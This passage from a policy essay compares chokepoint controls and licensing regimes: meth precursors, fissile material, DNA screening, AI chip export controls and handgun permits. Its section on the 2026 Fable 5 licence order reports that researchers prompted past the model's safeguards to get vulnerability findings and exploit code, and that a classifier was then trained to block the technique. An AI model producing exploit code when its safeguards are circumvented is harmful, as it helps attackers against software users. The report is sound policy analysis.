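A better reason for early intervention is that no penalty would deter some malicious users. The law can stop these users only by regulating whoever still controls the dangerous capability, such as a provider that can refuse their requests or a developer that has not yet published the weights.

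## Cheap enforcement at chokepoints and precursors

A methamphetamine laboratory can fit in a kitchen, so police would have to search a great many places to close every one. The drug's main ingredients are easier to control. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg 2013) explains that making ephedrine or the closely related pseudoephedrine takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. Production is also concentrated. These ingredients are *precursors*, inputs that someone needs to make a dangerous thing. The factories that produce them are a *chokepoint*, a stage of supply that most routes to the dangerous thing pass through and that few parties control.

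A good chokepoint has few suppliers, wrongdoers need what they supply, officials can track where it goes, no substitute works nearly as well, and controlling it places little burden on lawful users. Tap water would be a poor chokepoint because, although most chemistry requires it, it meets almost none of the other conditions. Each condition that is met makes a ban more likely to pass the earlier test.

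### Suppliers as gatekeepers

Controls at a chokepoint make private firms do part of the work of the police. The legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, analysed liability for people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He set four conditions for imposing it:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
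- The gatekeepers don't already have enough reason of their own to refuse.
- They can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them.
- Legal rules can get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

The third condition is often the hardest to meet. A chemist who turns away a suspicious customer achieves little if another shop serves him. The fourth condition can fail even when there is only one supplier, because a buyer can lie about who he is.

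### Two ephedrine suppliers in 1995

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tested the idea on a large scale in May 1995, when it shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the country. A 1993 law had ended a record-keeping exemption for distributors of certain ephedrine products and let the DEA revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent.

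Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, followed prices, purity, hospital records and arrests before and after the closures.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
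| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. The study had no control group, but the shock was sudden, its cause was known, and it is hard to think of another reason the drug's purity would collapse then.

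The evidence on other crime is less clear. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* describes an investigation by the Oregonian newspaper that found crime and addiction fell together when the authorities cut off the chemicals in 1995–96 and again in 1998–99. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. They called the operation quite possibly the DEA's greatest success against a major drug, but were disappointed that its benefits were so brief. *The War on Drugs*, a 2009 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded more harshly that Americans had given up the freedom to buy an ordinary decongestant and got little in return.

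As a rough estimate, if hospital admissions halve at once and then return steadily to normal over 18 months, the closures prevent about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a large benefit for closing two firms, but a small one if the controls burden honest customers for decades.

The market recovered partly because each rule left some source of the precursors uncontrolled. Dobkin and colleagues report that a 1988 law covered bulk powder but not tablets, the 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets, and a 1996 law limited larger sales but exempted blister packs. Each time, producers moved to whatever remained unregulated, and eventually many were buying cold medicine from pharmacies.

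Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted those sales too. Most of them limited quantities, put the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and asked buyers for identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that had acted with those that had not. They found that the laws cut the number of laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%, but found no change in methamphetamine's quality-adjusted price or in how many people tested positive for it. Imports from Mexico had grown at around the same time, and users found another supplier. Fewer laboratories still meant less toxic waste in people's homes.

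### Why fissile material is easier to control

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Uranium ore is common, but enriching it takes a large plant full of centrifuges, and making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to separate it from the spent fuel. No household product can replace either material, and hardly anyone outside governments and the nuclear industry has a lawful use for them.

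Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also do something that nobody did for cold medicine, which is to check the stock as well as the sales. For each period, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone might be able to make a bomb. At a site that handles 20 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1% is 0.2 kilograms, which is too little to matter. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, the same error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors there also rely on seals, cameras and continuous monitoring.

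No private group is known to have built a nuclear bomb, probably mainly because fissile material is scarce. Controls have worked less well against governments. North Korea expelled international inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. A chokepoint may not stop a state that can build its own plant to produce the input, even if it stops everyone who has to buy it.

### Explosives and made-to-order DNA

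Most precursors are ordinary products with legitimate uses. Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair and disinfects wounds, but terrorists have also made bombs from it. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* bars members of the public from having it and several other chemicals above set concentrations, unless they hold a licence from a country that issues them. The limits are meant to keep these products useful for ordinary purposes but make them much less useful for bombs.

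Businesses may still buy the stronger versions. The seller must ask who the customer is, what trade they are in and what they want the chemical for, check whether the answers are consistent, and keep a record for 18 months. If a purchase looks suspicious, the seller must report it within 24 hours. This is Mill's poison register with an added duty to report, which also applies to online marketplaces.

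The regulation, which has applied since February 2021, replaced a weaker one from 2013. In the preamble, the European Union says the earlier rules helped reduce the threat but did not adequately prevent criminals from getting the chemicals. It also warns that criminals can switch substances quickly, so the European Commission may add chemicals to the reporting list. There are far too many shops to supervise as closely as a reprocessing plant, and shop assistants are not experts in bombs. Kraakman's third and fourth conditions are therefore only partly met.

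Companies that make DNA to order are well placed to block dangerous orders because they can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and refuse to make any that match. Software does most of the checking. Companies began screening voluntarily after researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

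Screening of DNA orders is still mostly voluntary in late 2026. The White House issued a new policy on 5 November, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains it. Anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that approved software has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't apply to privately funded buyers.

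Two bills in Congress would go further, but neither had passed by mid-November. Sponsors introduced the House bill on 31 August, and it went to committee the same day, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The Senate bill would cover every company selling to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Britain has so far only issued guidance, though The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a law.

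Leaders of American DNA manufacturers have asked for mandatory screening, joining the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in signing the open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Kraakman's second condition explains why manufacturers might want a mandate. A company that screens bears a cost that its less careful rivals avoid, and a rule for everyone removes the rivals' advantage. Established firms may also like rules that are hard on newcomers, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the dangers.

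According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose, as a simplification, that 80% of providers screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picked a provider at random would then get through 28% of the time. If he could keep trying without consequences, he would have an 81% chance of success within five attempts. If the first refusal led the police to him, he would have only the one 28% chance. Reporting therefore matters almost as much as refusal. It also matters that he can't tell which providers don't screen, and Sentinel Bio has made this another of its goals.

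Foreign suppliers are the other gap, because customers could order from whichever country has the weakest screening. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread if foreign companies had to screen to sell to American customers, but that requirement would give companies without American customers no reason to screen.

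### The inputs of a frontier model

Developers train frontier models on specialised chips, whose supply is unusually concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells.

ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines have most of the features of a good chokepoint. Each one is about the size of a bus, costs well over $100 million and needs regular service from ASML, and there are only a few hundred. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one to China. But controlling the machines only limits who can make new advanced chips and does not affect chips already in use.

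Chips are harder to control than the machines because Nvidia has sold millions of them and a single chip fits in a suitcase. Most buyers want them for harmless work, so a general ban would prevent a lot of legitimate use. But small users rarely need 10,000 chips at once, so a rule that applied only to very large purchases would spare most buyers.

A large data centre is easy to find. One with 100,000 advanced chips can draw 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, so the electricity company knows about it and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. That makes it a good place to inspect a known developer. A developer who wanted to hide could spread training over several smaller sites, though this would be slower and more complicated. Satellite photographs also cannot show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or running a video service.

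Training data is a poor chokepoint. Most of it is text that anyone can copy from the internet, and copying it doesn't use it up. Specialised data may be an exception, because a few institutions hold it. The British government is considering whether to intervene in how closely AI companies work with academic institutions that hold large genome datasets, according to The Straits Times.

Skilled staff are scarce, but restricting where people may work takes away more of their freedom than restricting what they may buy. The United States has restricted work narrowly, by requiring its citizens and residents since October 2022 to have a licence to help make advanced chips at certain Chinese plants. Some left their jobs as a result. A country can enforce such a rule against its own people, but not against foreign engineers who learned the same skills elsewhere.

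### How the chip controls leak

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers a version that stayed just within the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies could also rent the banned chips in data centres abroad, because the rules mainly covered shipping chips rather than using them remotely.

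Smugglers also took chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly.

In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Over about seven months, they had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, or around 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Even an honest manufacturer can miss this sort of deception. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after a chip it had made for that customer turned up in a processor from Huawei, a company under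 American sanctions.

On the day the Justice Department announced the smuggling case, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the American government. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review, and required testing, checks on buyers and a limit on volume.

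Defenders of the sales argue that a complete embargo would leave China's huge market to Huawei and so fund a substitute. Critics answer that China cannot yet make enough good chips, so each H200 adds computing power it would otherwise lack. Both could be right over different periods. An embargo limits computing power most in its early years, when local chips are scarce, but it also gives local manufacturers the strongest reason to improve. The 25% share is a separate problem because it gives the government that controls the chokepoint a financial interest in letting chips through.

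### Training keeps getting cheaper

Even a perfect embargo would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months.

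The width of that range matters a great deal for policy. Suppose a government holds an excluded group to 1% of the chips it would need to train today's best model. If nothing else changed, the group would have to wait until the requirement had fallen a hundredfold:

| Computation needed halves every | Fall in one year | Time until 1% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
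| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 7.8 years |

If the group also doubled its stock of chips every year, the middle figure would drop to about 2.7 years.

Later work has moved the estimate in both directions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a late 2025 paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, compared models across many tests and found gains that were faster than in earlier studies but broadly consistent with them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the largest gains depended on scale, so small models had progressed much more slowly than people assumed. If this is right, a group with few chips benefits less than the table suggests, and the chokepoint lasts longer.

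By the time the excluded group reached today's frontier, other developers would have moved past it. Whether that lag is enough for safety depends on the capability. If defenders use their better models to repair software flaws in the meantime, an old model that can find those flaws becomes less dangerous, but one that could help someone make a biological virus might be just as dangerous as before.

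### Running a model takes far fewer chips

Training a model takes far more computation than using it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active number in the model for each *token*, or fragment of text, in the training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active number.

Take an invented model with 500 billion learned numbers, of which 100 billion are active at a time, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes

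6 × (100 billion) × (20 trillion) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training the model takes 10,000 chips about five weeks if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Once somebody has the finished weights, eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold and run the model. A long task that generates 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one six-millionth of the number used in training.

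An attacker may want to run many copies at once. A thousand copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need roughly 100 chips if each chip performed 100 trillion useful operations a second, a lower rate that allows for less efficient use. At $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $300 an hour. A company with millions of customers needs far more chips, so chip controls can limit a commercial service but have little effect on one attacker.

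### How long the chokepoint holds, and against whom

Chip controls work best against people who would have to train a frontier model themselves and who lack both money and government backing. A criminal gang cannot assemble 10,000 chips and the electricity to run them without someone noticing, and frontier training could remain this hard to hide for many years. A large developer could buy the chips, but a government that can inspect its data centres can set conditions on what it trains there.

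The controls only delay a rival state. If the state already had a tenth of the chips it needed, the same calculation gives a delay of a little over two years, with a range from about 17 months to almost four years. Smuggling and licensed sales shorten the delay, and better local chips would too. Two years could still be valuable if governments and companies used them to test models or strengthen defences, for the same reason that waiting for the study of the modified insect was worthwhile.

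The controls are least effective against someone who already has a model's weights. He may have downloaded them lawfully, since Chinese companies also publish capable models, including the one that helped Hugging Face stop the July attack. He needs only a few chips, so a supplier would have little reason to question his order.

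## Licences and permits between a ban and free possession

Hospitals keep morphine and some universities keep anthrax, but doing so without a licence is usually a crime. Licensing is one of several arrangements between a complete ban and free possession. These arrangements differ mainly in what someone must do before taking possession.

| Form | What comes first | When the activity may start |
|---|---|---|
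| Registration | Give a name and address | Once on the register |
| Notification | Describe the planned activity | At once, or after a waiting period if nobody objects |
| General permit | Check that the activity meets published conditions | As soon as it meets them |
| Individual permit | Apply, with evidence | When the authority approves the applicant |
| Prior approval | Ask about each product, sale or transfer | When the authority approves that one |

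The order is approximate. A general permit can be less demanding than a register, because someone who meets the permit's conditions may not have to notify anyone.

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2014) places permits on a spectrum between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it. People covered by a general permit may go ahead unless the authority withdraws its approval, while those who need an individual permit must wait until the authority approves. General permits also shift the authority's work to the start, because it has to study a whole class of activity before it can write the conditions.

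Whether a general or an individual permit is better depends on how much harm the activity could do and how much cases differ. Biber and Ruhl (2016) recommend general permits where both are low, individual permits where both are high, and something in between for the rest. A frontier model seems to need an individual permit, because it might do severe harm and its developer learns much of what it can do only by testing it. Biber and Ruhl would accept a lighter form if individual permits burdened small firms too heavily, or if the authority could not use the extra information they provide.

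### What a licence adds, and how it goes wrong

A licensing system tries to distinguish a chemist from a poisoner, whereas a ban treats them alike. The authority also learns from applications who holds the dangerous thing and where. It can revoke licences too, so a pistol owner who could lose his permit for careless storage has a reason to lock the gun in a safe.

Any authority that screens applicants will refuse some safe people and approve some dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 safe people and 10 dangerous people apply for a licence. A lenient test turns away 5% of the safe applicants and 80% of the dangerous ones, while a strict test turns away 20% of the safe and 90% of the dangerous. Each safe person refused loses $5,000. The table's last three columns add those losses to the harm done by the dangerous people who get through, for three levels of harm per person.

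| Rule | Safe people refused | Dangerous people admitted | Cost at $500,000 of harm each | Cost at $2 million each | Cost at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence needed | 0 | 10 | $5 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Lenient test | 50 | 2 | $1.25 million | $4.25 million | $20.25 million |
| Strict test | 200 | 1 | $1.5 million | $3 million | $11 million |
| Ban | 1,000 | 0 | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

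The lenient test produces the smallest total loss at the lowest level of harm, the strict test at the middle level, and the ban at the highest. Even the lenient test refuses about six safe people for every dangerous one, because safe applicants far outnumber dangerous ones. The figures leave out the cost of running the tests, and they assume that nobody gets the thing illegally and that dangerous people are already dangerous when they apply. Some people become dangerous years later, and then only a later check or a revoked licence can help.

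### Handgun permits

Most of the statistical evidence on licensing comes from American handgun laws. Under a permit-to-purchase law, a person needs a permit, usually from the police, to buy a handgun from any seller. Connecticut introduced such a law in 1995, which required a background check, a safety course and a minimum age of 21. Rudolph and colleagues (2015) compared Connecticut with a weighted average of other states whose gun homicide rates had followed a similar path before the law. They estimated that the law cut gun homicides by 40% over ten years, and found no similar fall in homicides without guns. When McCourt and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to 2017, the estimate fell to 28%.

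Missouri, by contrast, repealed its permit law in 2007. Webster and colleagues (2014) linked the repeal to a rise of about 23% in the gun homicide rate. A report from the Johns Hopkins Center for Gun Violence Solutions (2025) cites a 16% rise in the gun suicide rate over the five years after the repeal.

The evidence from the two states is more convincing together, because the laws changed in opposite directions and so did the deaths. But two states are a small sample, and Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University worked on all of these homicide studies.

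The research organisation RAND grades the evidence on each kind of gun law as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. In 2020, "moderate" meant that at least two studies supported a conclusion and none contradicted it (The Trace, 2020). That year, RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence that licensing reduces suicides as limited. The 2024 edition also rated the evidence on mass shootings as limited (The Trace, 2024).

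The final scheduled edition, which RAND (2026) published in January, draws on 207 studies and expresses "increased confidence" that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce both total and gun homicides. RAND chose the word "may" because researchers have only 50 states to compare and killings are rare enough that chance affects the figures, as its *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains. Webster told The Trace in 2020 that he disagreed with some of RAND's ratings and with how it grouped different laws.

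None of these studies compares licensing with a ban, or even with free possession. After Missouri's repeal, gun dealers still had to run a federal background check on each buyer, though private sellers did not. The studies suggest that requiring a permit has some benefit beyond that of dealers' background checks.

### Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens

American rules on pathogens combine several kinds of control from the first table. The government lists several dozen "select agents", among them anthrax and the Ebola virus, and a laboratory must register before it may hold one. This registration works like a licence, because officials examine the laboratory's safety and security plans before they approve it. The FBI checks every person who will have access. Registrations and personal approvals last at most three years, and each transfer to another laboratory needs its own approval.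 Laboratories must also keep inventories and report any theft, loss or release.

The rules make an exception for people who come across a select agent by accident. A hospital laboratory that finds one in a patient's sample doesn't have to register, provided it reports the finding and promptly destroys the sample or sends it to a registered laboratory.

Licensing lets officials suspend work until a fault is fixed. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the registration of the US Army's main biodefence institute, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because of how it decontaminated waste water. The institute made changes and resumed some of its research that November. A ban enforced only by prosecution would not have given officials this option.

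The same institute had employed the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted specialist with lawful access, which is the worst form of the second kind of error. After the attacks, Congress extended the rules in 2002 to cover possession as well as transfers. Nobody can say how many attacks the stricter rules have prevented, because such attacks were already rare.

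### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States imposed its first licence requirement on a frontier model that was already on the market. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, including requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for cyber defence.

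Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use it, even inside the United States and including its own employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting hold of the models.

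The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut off both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A licence can separate users only by traits the supplier can check. Nationality is also a poor guide to whether someone intends to attack a computer. The order was formally a licence requirement, but for two weeks it worked as a worldwide ban. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser quoted in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, thinks a ban was the real aim.

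The two sides never agreed on how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it enabled the use of a cyber weapon. Anthropic reported, from its own tests of its own product, that less capable models could find the same software flaws and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw a copy of Amazon's findings, also described the prompts as defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the order kept very little from attackers.

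Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. They argued that the order took the best tools away from the people who repair software. Mozilla, for example, had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed. According to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026), the signatories also wanted the government to make AI rules through a public process, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict no more than safety requires.

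Four members of Congress, from both parties, asked Lutnick in writing what criteria he had applied, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An applicant for an ordinary licence can look up the answers to such questions.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick relied on export law, which Congress wrote mainly for things that people ship or hand over, but users of a hosted model never receive its weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might control: the weights, dangerous answers such as working attack code, and any use of the model. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only the staff who handle them. The order seemed to cover all use, which is the hardest of the three to justify.

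American export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user receives no such release. The export agency said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

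According to the essay, the government will probably respond by pointing to *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Access would then be a slow way of copying the technology. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is just the sort of dual-use capability they exist for. Rozenshtein also finds the legal basis plausible, though he doubts it covers remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests many of its members thought existing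 law did not cover it.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on it, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

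He lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with those it found, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to new models important for national security, so that they could test them before release.

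Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. A classifier, like a licensing office, can approve dangerous requests or refuse harmless ones, and Anthropic had chosen a stricter test.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export agency, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. He added that AI companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate, according to S&P Global (2026).

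### What the laws on frontier AI require

Ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out. Under the executive order of 2 June, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it. The main laws on frontier developers don't require a licence either:

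| Rule | What it asks of developers | Must they wait for permission to release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission of the most powerful models, test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No, but the Commission can later restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents | No |
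| New York's RAISE Act | Register, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Offer early access, voluntarily | Not in law |

The European law comes closest to licensing. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations or the provider learns that it will. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The arrangement resembles one of Biber and Ruhl's general permits, because the provider may go ahead unless the Commission intervenes.

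The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to start registering in New York in November. Registration lets officials know whom to ask for information, but it does not give them the power to refuse a developer.

In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*, provides for independent organisations that evaluate models. An evaluation is a licensing test only if the developer has to pass it before release. Otherwise it is an audit, and its effect depends on who reads the results and what they can do about them.

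### Incumbents and the state

Biber and Ruhl accept that permits can protect established firms. Much of the cost of applying is fixed, and a company that has applied once finds it easier the next time. If a review of a new model cost $10 million, a developer with $70 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million would spend half its revenue on it.

Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms. California's heaviest duties, for instance, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But an exemption based on revenue is risky if a small firm can build a dangerous model. A threshold based on the model's capability would avoid that risk. The cost of a licence matters less at the frontier, where a newcomer already has to pay for thousands of chips. It would matter much more to people who adapt existing models, but a general permit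 may be enough for most of them.

The other objection is that permits give the state too much power. The law professor Richard Epstein called the permit power an "enormous power in the state" and, according to a review on Jotwell, thought permitting was a "racket" rife with abuse. An official who can refuse permission can demand almost anything in return for it. The Fable 5 case is a good example for critics, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. That doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, but without published criteria it is hard to rule out.

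Leicht fears that even voluntary review will concentrate power. Once the security agencies see every model first, they can delay a release by taking longer over their tests, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to object. He still thinks the security risks are real and some government control is inevitable. He would therefore divide the power by keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a law soon and relying on evaluators outside government.

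A stronger reply to Epstein's objection is that the state intervened even without a licensing law. Lutnick could shut down a model by letter, under a law meant for other things, with no hearing and no published test. A licensing statute could set criteria and deadlines and let developers appeal refusals in court. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process of this kind. As one of the largest developers, Anthropic could also afford the process more easily than most.

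Such a statute would help only if developers could read the criteria. In September 2026 the administration declined to publish its framework for access to frontier models. Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more regulation, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually wants less, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

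## Whether people switch to other means

A poisoner who cannot get sarin may use antifreeze instead. The earlier test allowed for such substitution with *s*, but it counted only people who do as much harm by other means. A replacement is often more harmful than the banned thing, or less. Let *s* now be the share who switch to anything else, and let *k* be the harm they do with the replacement, divided by the harm they would have done with the banned thing. The last factor in the test then becomes

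1 − *s* × *k*.

If a ban disarms 100 people, 30 of them switch, and the replacement is half as harmful, the ban prevents 85% of the harm. If the replacement is four times as harmful, those 30 people do as much harm as 120 would have done before, so the ban increases total harm. If all 100 switch to something a tenth as harmful, the ban prevents 90% of the harm.

The American law professor Katyal (1997), in *Deterrence's Difficulty*, argued that criminal law mostly ignores how people switch from one crime to another, because it treats crimes as unrelated. A heavier penalty for one crime may push people into another, just as a higher price for tea leads people to buy more coffee. The harm of the second crime then has to be subtracted from the benefit of deterring the first. Beccaria and Bentham had noticed that a thief who faces the same punishment for a small theft and a large one may as well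 commit the large one. Katyal extended the point to crimes of different kinds.

Discouraging one activity can also reduce others that go with it, just as people who buy less tea also buy fewer lemons. This counts in favour of some bans. For example, a set of burglar's tools does little harm by itself, but punishing people for having one may reduce burglary.

Katyal's main example of a switch to something worse was crack cocaine. Under an American law of the 1980s, possessing five grams of crack carried at least five years in prison, about the same sentence a dealer faced for carrying 375 grams of heroin. Between 1987 and 1996, the share of final-year school pupils who had ever tried crack fell from 5.4% to 3.3%, and the share who had tried heroin rose from 1.2% to 1.8%. But a household survey found that heroin use fell slightly. Katyal offered the example as a theoretical possibility, since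 nobody had studied whether the two trends were connected.

### Coal gas in Britain

In the 1950s, British homes used gas made from coal, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide, and about half of all suicides in England and Wales involved this gas. To save money, suppliers switched to gas made from oil and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. They weren't trying to prevent suicide, so the timing of the change did not depend on the suicide rate.

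*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) examined what happened next. Clarke reprinted the paper's yearly counts in 2012, and the middle column below shows total suicides minus gas suicides.

| Year | Domestic gas | Other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | 2,368 | 3,346 | 5,714 |
| 1968 | 988 | 3,596 | 4,584 |
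| 1975 | 23 | 3,670 | 3,693 |
| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

Between 1963 and 1975 the total number of suicides fell by 35%, while suicides were rising in most other European countries. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that as the carbon monoxide content of gas fell, gas suicides fell among men and women of every age group. He thought neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced such changes.

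The estimate of switching depends on the starting year. From 1963 to 1975, gas suicides fell by 2,345 and other suicides rose by 324, so switching offset at most about 14% of the fall. From 1958 to 1977, suicides by other methods rose by 1,275, nearly half the fall in gas suicides. But more than half of that rise came before 1963, by which time gas suicides had fallen by only 269, so much of the rise must have had another cause.

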